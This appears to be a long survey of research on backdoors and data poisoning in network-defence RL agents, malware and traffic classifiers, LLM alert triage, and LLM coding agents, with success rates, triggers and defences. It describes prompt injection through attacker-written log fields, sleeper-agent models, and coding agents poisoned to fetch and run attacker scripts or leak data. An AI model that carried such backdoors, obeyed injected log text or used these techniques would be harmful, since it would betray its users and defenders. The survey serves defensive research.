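In Highway Merge, the attack's success rate rose from 61.60% to 93.38% when Rathbun and colleagues improved the attacker's value estimates by supplying a value network trained in advance. So a task's difficulty gives limited protection against an attacker who can practise on a copy of it. An attacker could do this for CAGE 2, because its simulator is public.

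### From control of training to control of the simulator

Q-Incept assumes an attacker who can read and rewrite the victim's training records. Earlier attacks assumed similar or greater access. Kiourti and colleagues started this research in 2019 with TrojDRL, which adds a coloured block to the screen of an Atari video game and changes the rewards directly. It achieves nearly 100% success in Atari games when rewards have no limit, but often fails in other tasks. SleeperNets was a response to those failures and calculates how far to change each reward. BadRL concentrates on the most important states and tunes the trigger to the agent. Without the tuning, it often does worse than TrojDRL, probably because a bad action is hardest to teach in those states.

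*BACKDOORL* (2021) examined how to activate a backdoor without tampering with the victim's inputs. In its two-player games, the trigger is a short sequence of legal moves by the opponent. To build the victim, the attacker records an expert playing against a normal opponent and a deliberately bad player facing one that makes the trigger moves, then trains a network to imitate both. If the network has memory, the opponent may need to show the trigger for only one step. This trigger is closer to a network intrusion than a coloured block or an added indicator is, because red can also influence blue only through its moves. But the attacker has to produce the entire victim policy, so the attack suits a dishonest supplier rather than an outsider.

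More recent studies consider attackers with less access. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who publishes a doctored simulator. Many robotics simulators receive an action and return the next state, while the victim's own code calculates the reward. The developer of such a simulator cannot see or change the rewards, so all the attacks described so far would fail.

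Their attack, Daze, changes what happens after an action. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to a state. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out but returns the same state without the trigger. The agent then chooses again as usual, so it loses nothing by complying. If the agent responds with anything else, the simulator replaces its choices with random moves for several steps. Random moves nearly always earn less than the agent's own, so the agent learns to take the target action when the trigger appears. Rathbun and colleagues prove that if random moves are never part of an optimal policy, every optimal policy under Daze takes the target action in triggered states and still solves the original task.

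In three simulated robot tasks, with 1% of steps triggered, Daze had success rates of 92.4% to 98.5%. Versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets adapted to the same tasks reached at most 65.5%, although they could read and change rewards. In four Atari games, Daze reached 97.6% to 99.9% with a poisoning rate of 0.3%. The largest relative drop in benign return in the robot tasks was 11%, in a task where the poisoned agents differed from each other by more than that.

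Rathbun and colleagues then moved two poisoned policies onto real robots, in what they believe to be the first such demonstration. A small wheeled robot normally waited for another robot at a crossing. With the trigger in view, it accelerated, hardly turned and crashed. A larger robot that was carrying a ball to a table turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. The published speed measurements cover two runs, one with the trigger and one without, so they show that the backdoor can survive the move to hardware but not how often it succeeds. This matters for network defence because moving from a simulator to real equipment could have erased the backdoor.

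Nobody appears to have tried Daze on a network defence agent. The simulator behind CAGE 2 calculates blue's rewards itself, so a malicious supplier of that software could also tamper with the rewards, an option Daze does not assume. Daze would still have an advantage, because someone who inspected the reward code would find nothing wrong. Its punishment might be weak on a quiet network, where a random move is a Restore in 13 cases out of 145 and the agent loses an average of only 0.09 points per step. Random moves would lose far more points during an attack.

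### An opponent that loses on purpose

Developers often train agents against other agents, which they sometimes obtain from a third party. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a third-party opponent can plant a backdoor in the agent being trained just by playing against it. The attack, SCAB (supply-chain backdoor), does not tamper with the victim's observations, rewards or weights.

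The opponent contains one policy that tries to win, another that tries to lose as fast as possible, and a detector that infers the victim's last moves from changes on the screen. It usually plays to win, but occasionally it stands still for four steps, which is the trigger, and checks how the victim responds. If the victim makes the desired sequence of moves, the opponent loses on purpose until the victim has gained a set amount of reward. Otherwise it returns to normal play. The victim receives real rewards from the game and learns that making those moves when the opponent stands still earns reward.

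Liu and colleagues report a success rate above 90% and an 80% fall in the victim's return, with a 3% chance of starting the trigger. Both results come from the most favourable of 12 combinations of game, learning algorithm and network type, and the conference version of *Fox in the Henhouse* calls the success rate a peak. Across all 12, success ranged from 31.4% to 91.3%, and half were below 50%. The best results came from networks with a long memory, which can connect the response with a reward that arrives much later.

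The fall in return also depends on how often the attacker uses the trigger. In the video game Boxing, the victim's average return fell from 82.6 to 67.9 when its opponent spent 10% of its time on trigger moves, and to 13.1 at 30%. The attack wasn't always stealthy. In one version of Pong, the victim's return against a normal player fell from 18.9 to 15.3 at the 3% setting and to 12.2 at 5%, which an owner with a clean agent for comparison might have noticed.

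In the same Boxing setting, TrojDRL succeeded 99.1% of the time, BackdooRL 93.6% and SCAB 91.3%. Losing access therefore lowered the attacker's success rate only slightly in this case. But the opponent needs program code to switch between its policies and keep track of its losses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a plain neural network can't do all of this, so a buyer who expected only a file of weights would have reason to question the extra code.

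Of the triggers described here, SCAB's is the most relevant to an intruder, who can certainly pause for four steps. But a pause may be a poor signal on a network. The CAGE 2 defender can't see red directly, and an inactive intruder may look exactly like an absent one, so the backdoor could activate when no intruder is present. Red also has only a partial view of blue's moves, which would make the detector's task harder than in a game where both players share a screen. SCAB can't work with the fixed red scripts that come with CAGE 2, but it could if a developer replaced them with learned attackers from an outside supplier.

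### Corrupted components and edited weights

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) presents two attacks that don't require the victim's simulator or training partners. One, TrojanentRL, replaces the training program's rollout buffer with a malicious version. This version detects a white pixel in the corner of the image and changes observations and rewards to teach the target behaviour. Developers rarely inspect such components, partly because small changes to them can ruin training.

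The backdoor returns whenever the owner retrains the agent with the same component, even from scratch or with a different network. Vyas and colleagues describe the attack as needing much less access than earlier attacks. This is true of the initial access, since an altered library is enough, but once the malicious buffer is running, it can read and rewrite much the same information as TrojDRL can.

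Their second attack, InfrectroRL, edits the weights of a trained agent. It selects one neuron in each layer to form a path through the network, then changes the weights so that the path stays inactive on ordinary inputs but pushes the output towards the target action when the trigger appears. The attacker needs the weights and the permitted range of each input, but no training data, and the calculation takes minutes on a graphics processor. In tests on six Atari games, Vyas and colleagues found that both attacks rivalled the best training-time attacks. In his thesis, Vyas reports that InfrectroRL worked with triggers of every size from 1 to 12 in four games. When he removed the altered path, the agents' returns matched those of clean agents, which suggests that the backdoor is separate from the learned policy and barely interferes with it.

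InfRLhammer, the attack on memory in the same thesis, makes the agent load one block of its own weights in place of another, without changing the weights themselves. It does this by flipping bits in the page table, which the computer uses to find where each block of data lies in memory. The attack relies on Rowhammer, an effect in which repeated access to one row of memory can disturb neighbouring rows and flip bits there. The attacker needs to know the whole model to work out beforehand which swap would produce the target action when the trigger appears and leave normal play unaffected.

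Vyas reports that InfRLhammer outperformed TrojDRL in four Atari games. However, he simulated the bit flips in software and lists a test on real memory as future work. On real hardware, an attacker would also have to find memory cells that flip in the right places, and might have to get around error correction. The result shows that swapping a few blocks of weights can backdoor an agent of this size, but not how often an attacker could carry out the swap.

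These attacks require different kinds of access, so they don't form a simple progression towards weaker attackers. InfrectroRL requires full knowledge of the agent's weights but no role in training. An attacker using SCAB must take part in every training game, but doesn't need to know the weights. Which attack is easier depends on how the organisation obtains its agent. A team that trains its own defender in an internal simulator is at little risk from SCAB, and at more risk from an altered library or an employee who can replace the saved weights.

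### How far the games resemble a network

Most of this evidence comes from video games, grid worlds and simulated robots. Vyas's thesis reviews autonomous network defence in detail, but its experiments use only Atari games and MiniGrid, a set of small maze tasks. He lists applying all of his methods to network defence as future work. Newer studies still use the same games. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reports nearly 100% success in 12 Atari games. Q-Incept on the factory network appears to be the only published backdoor experiment on a network defence agent.

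Games favour the attacker in several ways. An Atari screen contains thousands of pixels, and many of them barely affect play, such as those in the top left corner where Q-Incept puts a small checkerboard. A trigger there doesn't interfere with information the agent needs. In a network observation, every bit describes some machine, and the intruder can't set most of them. An Atari player also sees nearly everything that matters on the screen, whereas blue works from incomplete and partly false alerts. The factory network resisted TrojDRL and SleeperNets, and Q-Incept needed a higher poisoning rate there, which suggests that success rates in games overstate how well these attacks would work on networks.

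Games understate the danger in one respect. A few wasted moves in a game often do no harm, but a single Sleep at the wrong moment can give red root access on the factory network. A backdoor with a modest success rate could therefore be worth planting if the intruder can choose when to use it and try again after a failure.

A more informative experiment would run on the repaired simulator and keep Sleep as the target action, but use a trigger made of events that red can cause. It would report how many points blue loses while the trigger is present, and train enough agents to detect a loss of 10 points in ordinary games. It should also count how often the trigger occurs by accident, because an owner would soon notice a defender that chose Sleep when no attacker had caused the trigger.

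## Experiments on models that judge files, traffic and alerts

Whoever writes a malicious program controls almost everything in the file, and an intruder generates much of the traffic that a company's sensors record. Attackers can therefore put a trigger into the input of a malware or traffic classifier more easily than into that of a network defence agent, whose observations describe machines the attacker may not have reached yet. A single wrong verdict can also let a malicious file run or close the only alert about an attack.

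Getting the backdoor into the model is harder. Security companies train malware classifiers on files from shared feeds that anyone can submit to, but the labels usually come from a pool of antivirus engines. An attacker can therefore add files but can't choose their labels. In *clean-label poisoning*, the attacker works within this limit by submitting only harmless files, which keep their correct label, "benign".

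### How correct labels teach a false rule

In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), Severi, Meyer and colleagues attacked classifiers that represent each file as a list of numbers, called features, such as its size. The attacker takes harmless programs, sets a few features to chosen values and submits the altered files. A classifier trained on them learns to treat that combination of values as a sign of harmless software. The attacker can then disguise malware by giving it the same values.

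Severi and colleagues chose the trigger using SHAP, a method based on Shapley values that estimates how far each feature pushes a verdict towards "benign" or "malicious". They picked features with a large influence, then gave them values that were rare or only weakly associated with either class. Few ordinary files have this combination of values, so the model learns how to treat it mostly from the poisoned files.

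The attack was tested on EMBER, a public dataset of features from 1.1 million Windows programs, including a labelled training set of 600,000. The attacker poisoned 6,000 of the training files, or 1%, using a trigger of eight features out of 2,351. The test malware had all been detected by a clean model before the trigger was added. With the trigger, a poisoned LightGBM model, which combines many decision trees, detected less than 3% of it. The model's accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average. A neural network needed a larger trigger, and still detected about 5% of the malware when the trigger had 32 features.

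These results assume that the attacker can set any feature, which isn't true of a real program. Most EMBER features come from hashing, which turns text from the file into a fixed set of counts that are hard to control. Of the other 35 features, only 17 can change without affecting others. With a trigger limited to those 17 and the same 1% of files poisoned, the best attack on LightGBM made it miss 44% of triggered malware. The neural network missed 59% under one version of the attack.

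### Keeping the program working

A file must also still work after the trigger is added. Severi and colleagues built a tool that writes the trigger into Windows programs, applied it to 100 harmless and 100 malicious files, and ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated test machine. Every harmless file the tool could alter stayed harmless, but only 61% to 66% of the altered malware still behaved maliciously. The tool failed on some files, mostly because they were already larger than the trigger required. Severi and colleagues estimate that an attacker could use up to 75% of the harmless files and 47% of the malware in such feeds. An attacker who writes new malware can instead design it to work with the trigger.

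Some detectors, such as MalConv, read a program's raw bytes. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid a 96-byte trigger in the DOS header, an old part of Windows files that the system mostly ignores. When they updated an already trained MalConv on a set of files with 1% poisoned, it classified only 5.5% of triggered malware as harmless. It already classified the harmless programs correctly, so the update taught it little about the trigger.

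RAMP gives the model a reason to learn the trigger by running an evasion attack in reverse. Before adding the trigger, the attacker inserts up to 20,000 bytes that make a harmless program look malicious to the current detector. The program is still labelled "benign", and the trigger is the one thing the attacker puts in every poisoned file, so the model learns to rely on it. At the same poisoning rate, the success rate rose to an average of 73% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Xin and colleagues summarise this result as more than 90%, which one of their models reached but the average did not.

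MalConvGCG, a later version of the detector, resisted much better, with average attack success of 14% when 1% of files were poisoned and 46% when 10% were. However, when Xin and colleagues combined RAMP with a trigger optimised by an earlier attack, success exceeded 99% with 1% of files poisoned.

The researchers checked 1,000 files from each version of the attack and found that all had a valid structure, but did not run them. They also submitted 100 from each version to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. Only 1% of these were flagged by five or more engines, so nearly all would have kept their "benign" label. The attacker needs to see the detector's scores, and the search as described takes about 1,000 queries per file. For the 320 files that made up 1% of the training set, that is at least 320,000 queries, which a vendor might notice.

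### Filtering the training files

A trigger made of rare values is easy to learn and also easy to find. Severi and colleagues filtered the poisoned EMBER data with an isolation forest, an algorithm that flags examples that are easy to separate from the rest. The filter used the 32 most important features and removed all 6,000 poisoned files, along with about 11,000 ordinary harmless ones. After retraining, LightGBM again caught 99% of triggered malware. When the attacker instead chose values that occur together in real harmless programs, the filter found only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files, but this attack was weaker and made LightGBM miss just 17% of triggered malware.

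This suggests that an attacker must choose between strength and stealth. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, found that this trade-off can nearly disappear if the attacker poisons the harmless files that most resemble malware. They used the same trigger features throughout and varied only how the attacker chose their values. The table gives results for LightGBM with 1% of the training files poisoned, on the 2018 and 2024 editions of EMBER. "Removed" is the share of poisoned files that an isolation forest found.

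| How the attacker chose the values | Success, 2018 | Removed, 2018 | Success, 2024 | Removed, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Values near the top of the usual range | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
| Values with little influence that occur together | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| Harmless-looking values that occur together | 86.9% | 0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |

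On the 2024 data, an attacker could therefore succeed as often as with rare values while losing only a tenth of the poisoned files to the filter. The choice of which files to poison mattered just as much. When Utomo and colleagues poisoned randomly chosen harmless files from the 2024 data, no method succeeded more than 17.4% of the time. They ran each test three times, on one type of model, and changed only the numbers that describe a file. Nobody has shown that real programs carrying these triggers would still work.

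### A backdoor for one author's malware

Malware authors gain little from protecting other people's malware, so Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, designed a narrower backdoor. They computed a trigger that works only when combined with traits that members of one malware family already share, so it should not protect other malware.

The dataset contained 149,534 Android apps, of which 14,775 were malware from 400 families. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 harmless apps, and tested the attack with each of ten malware families as the protected family. The trigger got between 74% and 98% of the protected family's samples past the classifier, but it was less consistent at excluding other malware. With Leadbolt as the protected family, 92.7% of its triggered samples passed, compared with 8.7% of other triggered malware. With Cussul, the figures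 were 91.6% and 66.3%.

These figures come from edited feature lists, as in Utomo and colleagues' tests. But Yang and colleagues also built the triggers into real apps by transplanting working code from harmless ones. The transplanted code often changes other features too, which made the backdoor slightly easier to detect, though the researchers report that it remained effective.

A narrow backdoor is harder to find by testing. A buyer who happened to try the Leadbolt trigger on a varied collection of malware would find that the model still caught most of the samples.

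### Poisoned network traffic

Traffic classifiers usually take summaries of many connections as input, so an attacker can't set the features directly. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023), the input is statistics for one computer and one port over 30 seconds, such as the number of connections and the bytes sent. The attacker can add connections but can't remove any that the malware needs, so they set high target values for eight influential statistics. They then search recorded malicious traffic for a run of connections that comes close to those values. The attacker adds that run to harmless traffic in the training data to plant the backdoor, and later adds it to malicious traffic to activate it.

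On CTU-13, a set of recordings from a university network that includes a botnet called Neris, the attack succeeded against a decision-tree model up to 70% of the time when the attacker poisoned 0.1% of the training examples, and success reached 95% at 1%. A neural network was generally more resistant. The attacker didn't need to query the victim's classifier, because a simple decision tree trained on the attacker's own data identified suitable statistics. The attack counts as clean-label only if whoever labels the traffic still considers it harmless after the attacker adds connections copied from a botnet.

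Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *PCAP-Backdoor*, inserted short bursts of extra packets into harmless traffic from a single device, which shifted the averages that the detector calculates. The packets followed the network protocols closely enough that Wireshark, a standard analysis tool, raised no warnings. With 2% of the training data poisoned, bursts added to attack traffic hid 98% of one kind of flooding attack on an industrial control system and 78% of attacks that intercepted its messages. The bursts hid only 39% of traffic from Mirai, a botnet of household devices, probably because each device contributed few packets.

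Such success rates can overstate the effect of poisoning, because the extra traffic may also mislead a clean detector. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a case on CTU-13 in which a trigger, with details generated to resemble ordinary traffic, fooled an unpoisoned neural network. Cleaning the training data wouldn't stop this trigger, because it works as an evasion attack. Chathoth and Lee compare their attack with label flipping, which uses no trigger, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the bursts would achieve without poisoning.

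For triggers that do depend on poisoning, the 2024 study offers a defence that needs no trusted data. The defence groups the "benign" training examples by their most important features and assumes the largest group is clean. It then trains a model on that group and the known malicious examples, and repeatedly adds the groups that the model already predicts best. Discarding the last 20% of groups cut the attack's success on CTU-13 to between 0% and 6.45%. It also made the detector less accurate in some settings, because the discarded groups included unusual but genuine traffic.

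Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, assumed an attacker who can also change labels, for example by publishing a doctored dataset. Their trigger was an unusual value of a packet's time-to-live, a counter that the sender sets and each router lowers by one. The highest value in a connection was normally 62 to 64, and they used 66. They put the trigger in 1% of the data and relabelled the malicious examples in that 1% as benign.

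The resulting detector caught 91.34% of malicious connections without the trigger and 5.19% with it, which shows that the trigger caused the failure. The failure barely affected overall accuracy, which fell from 99.29% to 97.79% when every connection carried the trigger, because only about 2% of the test connections were malicious.

### Did the "Alice" experiment produce a backdoor?

Karlsen and Eilertsen did not make that comparison in their alert triage experiment. The Llama and Qwen models they trained on Alice's mislabelled alerts dismissed every malicious alert from her in the test. Both scored 82.7% on the ordinary validation alerts, while the versions trained on clean data scored 96% and 86%.

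Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that poisoning created a blind spot for one user, Alice. But they report no figure for malicious alerts from other users, and a model that labelled every alert "benign" would have given the same result on Alice's alerts and scored about 85% overall.

The exact scores strengthen this doubt. Before any training, Qwen labelled none of Alice's alerts benign and scored 17.3% on the validation alerts. If 17.3% of the validation alerts were malicious, a model that always answered "malicious" would get that score, and one that always answered "benign" would get 82.7%, as both poisoned models did. The stated split would leave 100 validation alerts, but a single run on 100 alerts can't produce a score of 82.7%. A set of 150 alerts, 26 of them malicious, would fit every reported score.

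The same arithmetic can test whether Alice's name mattered in the clean models. Suppose that each model dismissed everyone's malicious alerts as often as it dismissed Alice's, and never flagged a harmless one. The clean Llama model, which dismissed 20% of her alerts, would then be right on all the benign alerts and on 80% of the malicious ones:

82.7% + 0.80 × 17.3% = 96.5%

| Model | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed | Score if the name made no difference | Reported score |
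|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, clean training | 20% | 96.5% | 96% |
| Qwen, clean training | 71% | 87.7% | 86% |
| Llama, poisoned | 100% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Qwen, poisoned | 100% | 82.7% | 82.7% |

All four scores are close to what models that ignored the name would have produced. Other patterns of error could add up to the same totals, so the scores don't prove that the poisoned models missed every attack. But the published results don't show that these models had a backdoor.

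A general failure to detect malicious alerts would also be easy to explain. The alerts were deliberately simple and all had the same structure. The poisoned dataset contained 850 benign alerts, 150 correctly labelled malicious alerts, and 100 similar malicious alerts mislabelled as benign, which differed mainly in the user's name. These labels would have been contradictory for a model that had not learned to use the name. Answering "benign" every time would have matched 950 of the 1,100 labels, or 86%.

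Running the poisoned models on the same malicious alerts under other names would show whether the backdoor is specific to Alice or the models now dismiss malicious alerts in general. If it is specific to her, the share dismissed would fall to about a clean model's level; otherwise it would stay near 100%. Training another model on 100 extra alerts from Alice with correct labels would show whether the false labels caused the effect or whether repeating her name was enough.

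The answer affects how dangerous the model is. Triage models miss some attacks even when nobody has tampered with them, but one that dismisses every alert would fail a test with a handful of known attacks. A model that dismisses only Alice's alerts would pass unless the tester happened to use her name. The "Quartz ledger" example showed that language models can learn such narrow triggers, but it is unclear whether these two did.

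### Misleading a sound model through its logs

An attacker can also get a triage model to dismiss an attack without tampering with the model's training. The defender's logs contain text that the sender of the traffic chooses, such as web addresses, attempted user names and the browser's description of itself. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) added text to such fields and gave the logs to gpt-4o-mini, a small, unpoisoned OpenAI model. Each test used artificial log entries, 120 malicious and 80 harmless.

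Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model classify a malicious entry as benign. A fake note from a security administrator saying that the entry was approved did so 68% of the time on the same kind of entries. The model evidently recognised the malicious entries by default, so the content of the note must have changed its verdict.

Summaries were easier to manipulate. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a forged verdict, distorted 96% of them. In these summaries, the model usually left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. It rarely wrote the word "benign", so a monitor that looked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these cases.

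Pandey and Bhujang then tried three defences. Marking each field as untrusted data reduced the false note's success in classification from 68% to 15%. Adding a keyword filter to the marking gave 22%, and restricting the model to a fixed set of answers gave 33%. Each figure is uncertain by about eight points, so the filter may have made no difference, but the fixed answers probably did worse than marking alone. The forged ending still distorted 38% of summaries when the model had to choose from fixed templates. These rates come from one small model and may not hold for newer ones.

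A wrongly closed alert looks the same to an analyst whether a backdoor or planted text caused it. Running the original alert through a clean version of the same model can help tell which. Removing the suspicious text and rerunning the alert doesn't, because the text could itself be a trigger. If the clean version also dismisses the alert, the text can mislead a model without the backdoor, so replacing the model with a clean copy won't help. Pandey and Bhujang recommend keeping attacker-written fields separate from instructions, requiring the model to cite the fields that support a benign verdict, and having a person review serious cases. If only the suspect model dismisses the alert, the fault is in its weights, and its owner needs to retrain it from trusted data or replace it.

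## Experiments on language-model agents that run commands

A triage model that only returns verdicts can at worst close an alert about a real attack. Many language-model agents can also run commands, edit files and call other programs, so a backdoor in one of them can start an attack. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent works. The model reads its task and writes either a message or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. A surrounding program, the *harness*, carries out the call, adds the result to the model's input, and prompts the model for the next step. The harness often has all the permissions of the user who started it.

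Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras* that a single short command can be enough to fetch a script from the attacker's server and run it. The script can read whatever the agent can read, including source code, passwords and cloud credentials, and send it out. The attacker can also rewrite the script later without touching the model again. The damage is therefore limited by the agent's permissions and hardly depends on the size of the backdoor. Matsuoka (2026) notes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that, whatever a model's weights contain, an agent without write access to protected data can't delete it, and a model on an isolated machine can't send anything out. By the same logic, a security agent that can only look things up could leak details of an investigation, while one that can isolate machines and reset accounts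 could lock the defenders out of their own network.

### Triggers in the request and triggers met during the task

A *request trigger* is part of what the user asks for, such as the name of a company's code repository, and it lets the attacker choose which users to harm. An *observation trigger* appears later, in something the agent reads while it works. Zeng and colleagues give the examples of a date in the terminal and a test program's output that names a production database server. This kind of trigger can keep the backdoor inactive until the agent reaches a particular machine, even if the user never mentioned that machine.

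Outsiders can rarely put a backdoor trigger in the user's request, but they can often put one in other text the agent will read. This is especially easy with a security agent, because its job includes reading log fields that intruders have filled in. If the trigger is a date, nobody has to deliver it, and the backdoor would activate in every copy of the model on the same day.

The harness can be part of the trigger too. Syros and colleagues built a backdoor that needed both trigger text and one particular tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With the tool available, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time on a model with 4 billion parameters and 95.0% on one with 9 billion. Without the tool, or in a different harness, it never succeeded. Even a buyer who typed the trigger text into an ordinary chat window would have seen nothing wrong, so a test has to give the model the same tools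 it will have in use.

### The experiments of 2024

Two papers from 2024 are the usual starting point. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure or vulnerable code depending on a simple trigger, such as the year in the prompt. The behaviour survived later safety training. These models only produced text, so someone still had to use the code before it could do harm. In *BadAgent*, Wang and colleagues put backdoors in agents that use tools. A small share of poisoned training examples was enough to make the agents misuse their tools when a trigger appeared in the request or in what the agent observed. Further training on clean examples did not reliably remove the behaviour.

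Syros and colleagues adapted BadAgent's approach to the same two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which write out their reasoning before they act, and tested the agents on five open-source code repositories that were not in the training data. The attack succeeded 1.0% of the time on the smaller model and never on the larger. But the larger model ran the attacker's command 60.9% of the time on tasks like those in training, so it had evidently learned the backdoor but did not apply it to unfamiliar work. These findings are compatible with the 2024 results because Wang and colleagues used models without this reasoning stage, but their success rates can't be assumed to hold for current agents.

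### How many poisoned documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly the same, even though that number made up a 43 times smaller share of the largest dataset than of the smallest. Earlier studies assumed that attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make the largest models the hardest to poison, because someone who can only post pages on the public web would have to post more of them as the dataset grew.

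The number of poisoned documents an attack needs may be large even if it stays constant as models grow, and it probably depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose a demanding behaviour, running a command that fetches and executes the attacker's script. They pretrained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, was poison. They then trained each model into a command-line agent using only clean data.

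Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols inside a block of text attached to an unrelated task, much as in a prompt injection. The other was an ordinary file path that contained a particular company's name and was part of the user's request. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent wrote the attacker's command in at least one of 32 tries, because a deployed agent encounters its trigger many times. The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded beside the success rate for a single try, averaged over three training runs.

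| Model size | Ordinary path, one try | Ordinary path, best of 32 | Rare string, one try | Rare string, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Success rose with model size in every column, but individual runs varied widely. The best-of-32 figure for the middle model and the ordinary path, for example, ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

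The rare string's successes must have been concentrated in a minority of tasks. If each try had an independent 1.8% chance of producing the command, about 44% of prompts would have had at least one success in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. An attacker who fails on one task may therefore gain little by retrying it.

The gap between the two triggers also reflects a difference between the tasks. The requests with a file path asked the agent to set something up, so downloading and running a script was a natural response, and one published example even mentioned a remote setup script. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues left out download and installation tasks because these might have prompted the command on their own. Clean models never wrote the attacker's command on either set, which shows that the poisoning caused it. But the trigger-free controls that Hu and colleagues describe used general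 shell tasks, not setup requests with another company's path, so we can't tell from the 92.7% how much the model relied on the company's name.

Fewer poisoned documents made the attack much weaker. In a single run of the largest model with the rare string, 500,000 poisoned documents gave a best-of-32 rate of 20.0%, 50,000 gave 0.8% and 2,500 gave 1.4%. The last two rates are 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000, so the difference between them is probably chance. A few thousand poisoned documents had an effect that survived clean training, but they did not make the attack reliable. Hu and colleagues kept the size of the dataset fixed, so they did not test whether Souly and colleagues' finding, that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the dataset grows, also applies to commands.

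Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose gave the 92.7% result, while those that imitated conversations with an agent gave 3.2%. A data filter that looked for suspicious conversations would have missed the more effective kind. General benchmarks would not have revealed the poisoning either, since the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on them after pretraining and the clean one 58.3%. All of these models were weak agents by current standards, and even the largest matched the reference command exactly only about one time in nine.

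### Poison in the later stages of training

An attacker who fine-tunes an open model and uploads the result has far more control than someone who posts web pages. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) described this route in *Trained to betray*, published on Microsoft's security blog on 12 November. They discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can both lead coding agents to execute an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which measures how much poisoned data such an attack needs.

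Syros and colleagues used about 2,400 solved coding tasks and added poisoned sessions in which the agent met a trigger in a tool's output and issued the attacker's command. They tried three commands, which deleted the project's files, leaked everything the user later typed at the command line, or opened the machine to remote control. On unfamiliar repositories, the results depended heavily on the amount of poison:

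- With up to 10 poisoned sessions for every 100 clean tasks, the attack never succeeded. Syros and colleagues tested these low rates only with the leaking command.
- With 25 per 100, it succeeded 33% to 63% of the time, depending on the command and the model.
- With 50 per 100, it succeeded 84% to 95% of the time.

The highest setting used about 1,200 poisoned sessions. Each had a matching clean copy to teach the model not to act without the trigger, and with these copies included, poisoned sessions made up a quarter of the training set. Nobody could add that much to another team's data unnoticed, but a dishonest publisher can use as much as they like. The clean copies seem to have worked, since the models issued the command without a trigger in only one of the 12 main combinations of model, command and poison level, and in 5% of tests for that combination.

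Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) needed much less poisoned data than Syros and colleagues. In *Malice in Agentland*, they found that a small number of poisoned demonstrations made agents leak confidential user information with over 80% success on two standard benchmarks. The attack worked through poisoned fine-tuning data, a base model that already had a backdoor, and tampering with the environment that an agent's training relies on. Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. At low levels of poison, Syros and colleagues' models sometimes ran the command on tasks like those in training, and failed only when the repositories were new.

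Poisoned fine-tuning made the models less capable, so Syros and colleagues added a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the 4-billion-parameter model had fallen from 42.9% to 38.1% and recovered to 40.9%. On an easier terminal benchmark it ended at 35.6%, above its original 31.0%, and the attack success rate rose slightly, to 96.2%. They say that such gains give victims a reason to adopt the poisoned model. However, the original model had no extra reinforcement learning, so an honest developer might have achieved the same gain by adding it. The 9-billion-parameter model fell from 54.3% to 47.4% on SWE-bench Verified and did not recover, finishing at 47.3%, mostly because it ran out of time more often. A buyer who compared it with the original could have noticed the drop.

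The attack also depended on the poisoned models writing in their reasoning that they had seen the trigger. When Syros and colleagues left this statement out of the training examples, the attack almost never succeeded on new repositories. Anyone who read the reasoning could therefore have noticed the backdoor, though Syros and colleagues expect that more elaborate training could hide it.

A backdoor learned in one harness worked less well in others. The smaller model ran the command 97.0% of the time in Claude Code, 74.0% in a harness called Pi and 37.3% in OpenAI's Codex, which expects commands in a different form. The larger model's rates were 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0%.

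### Fewer than ten edited neurons

An attacker who can write to a finished model's weights may not need to retrain it to plant a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft showed in November 2026 that changing fewer than ten neurons can create a working one. They call the attack Lazarus and credit its central idea to Claude Code, which discovered it on its own in February.

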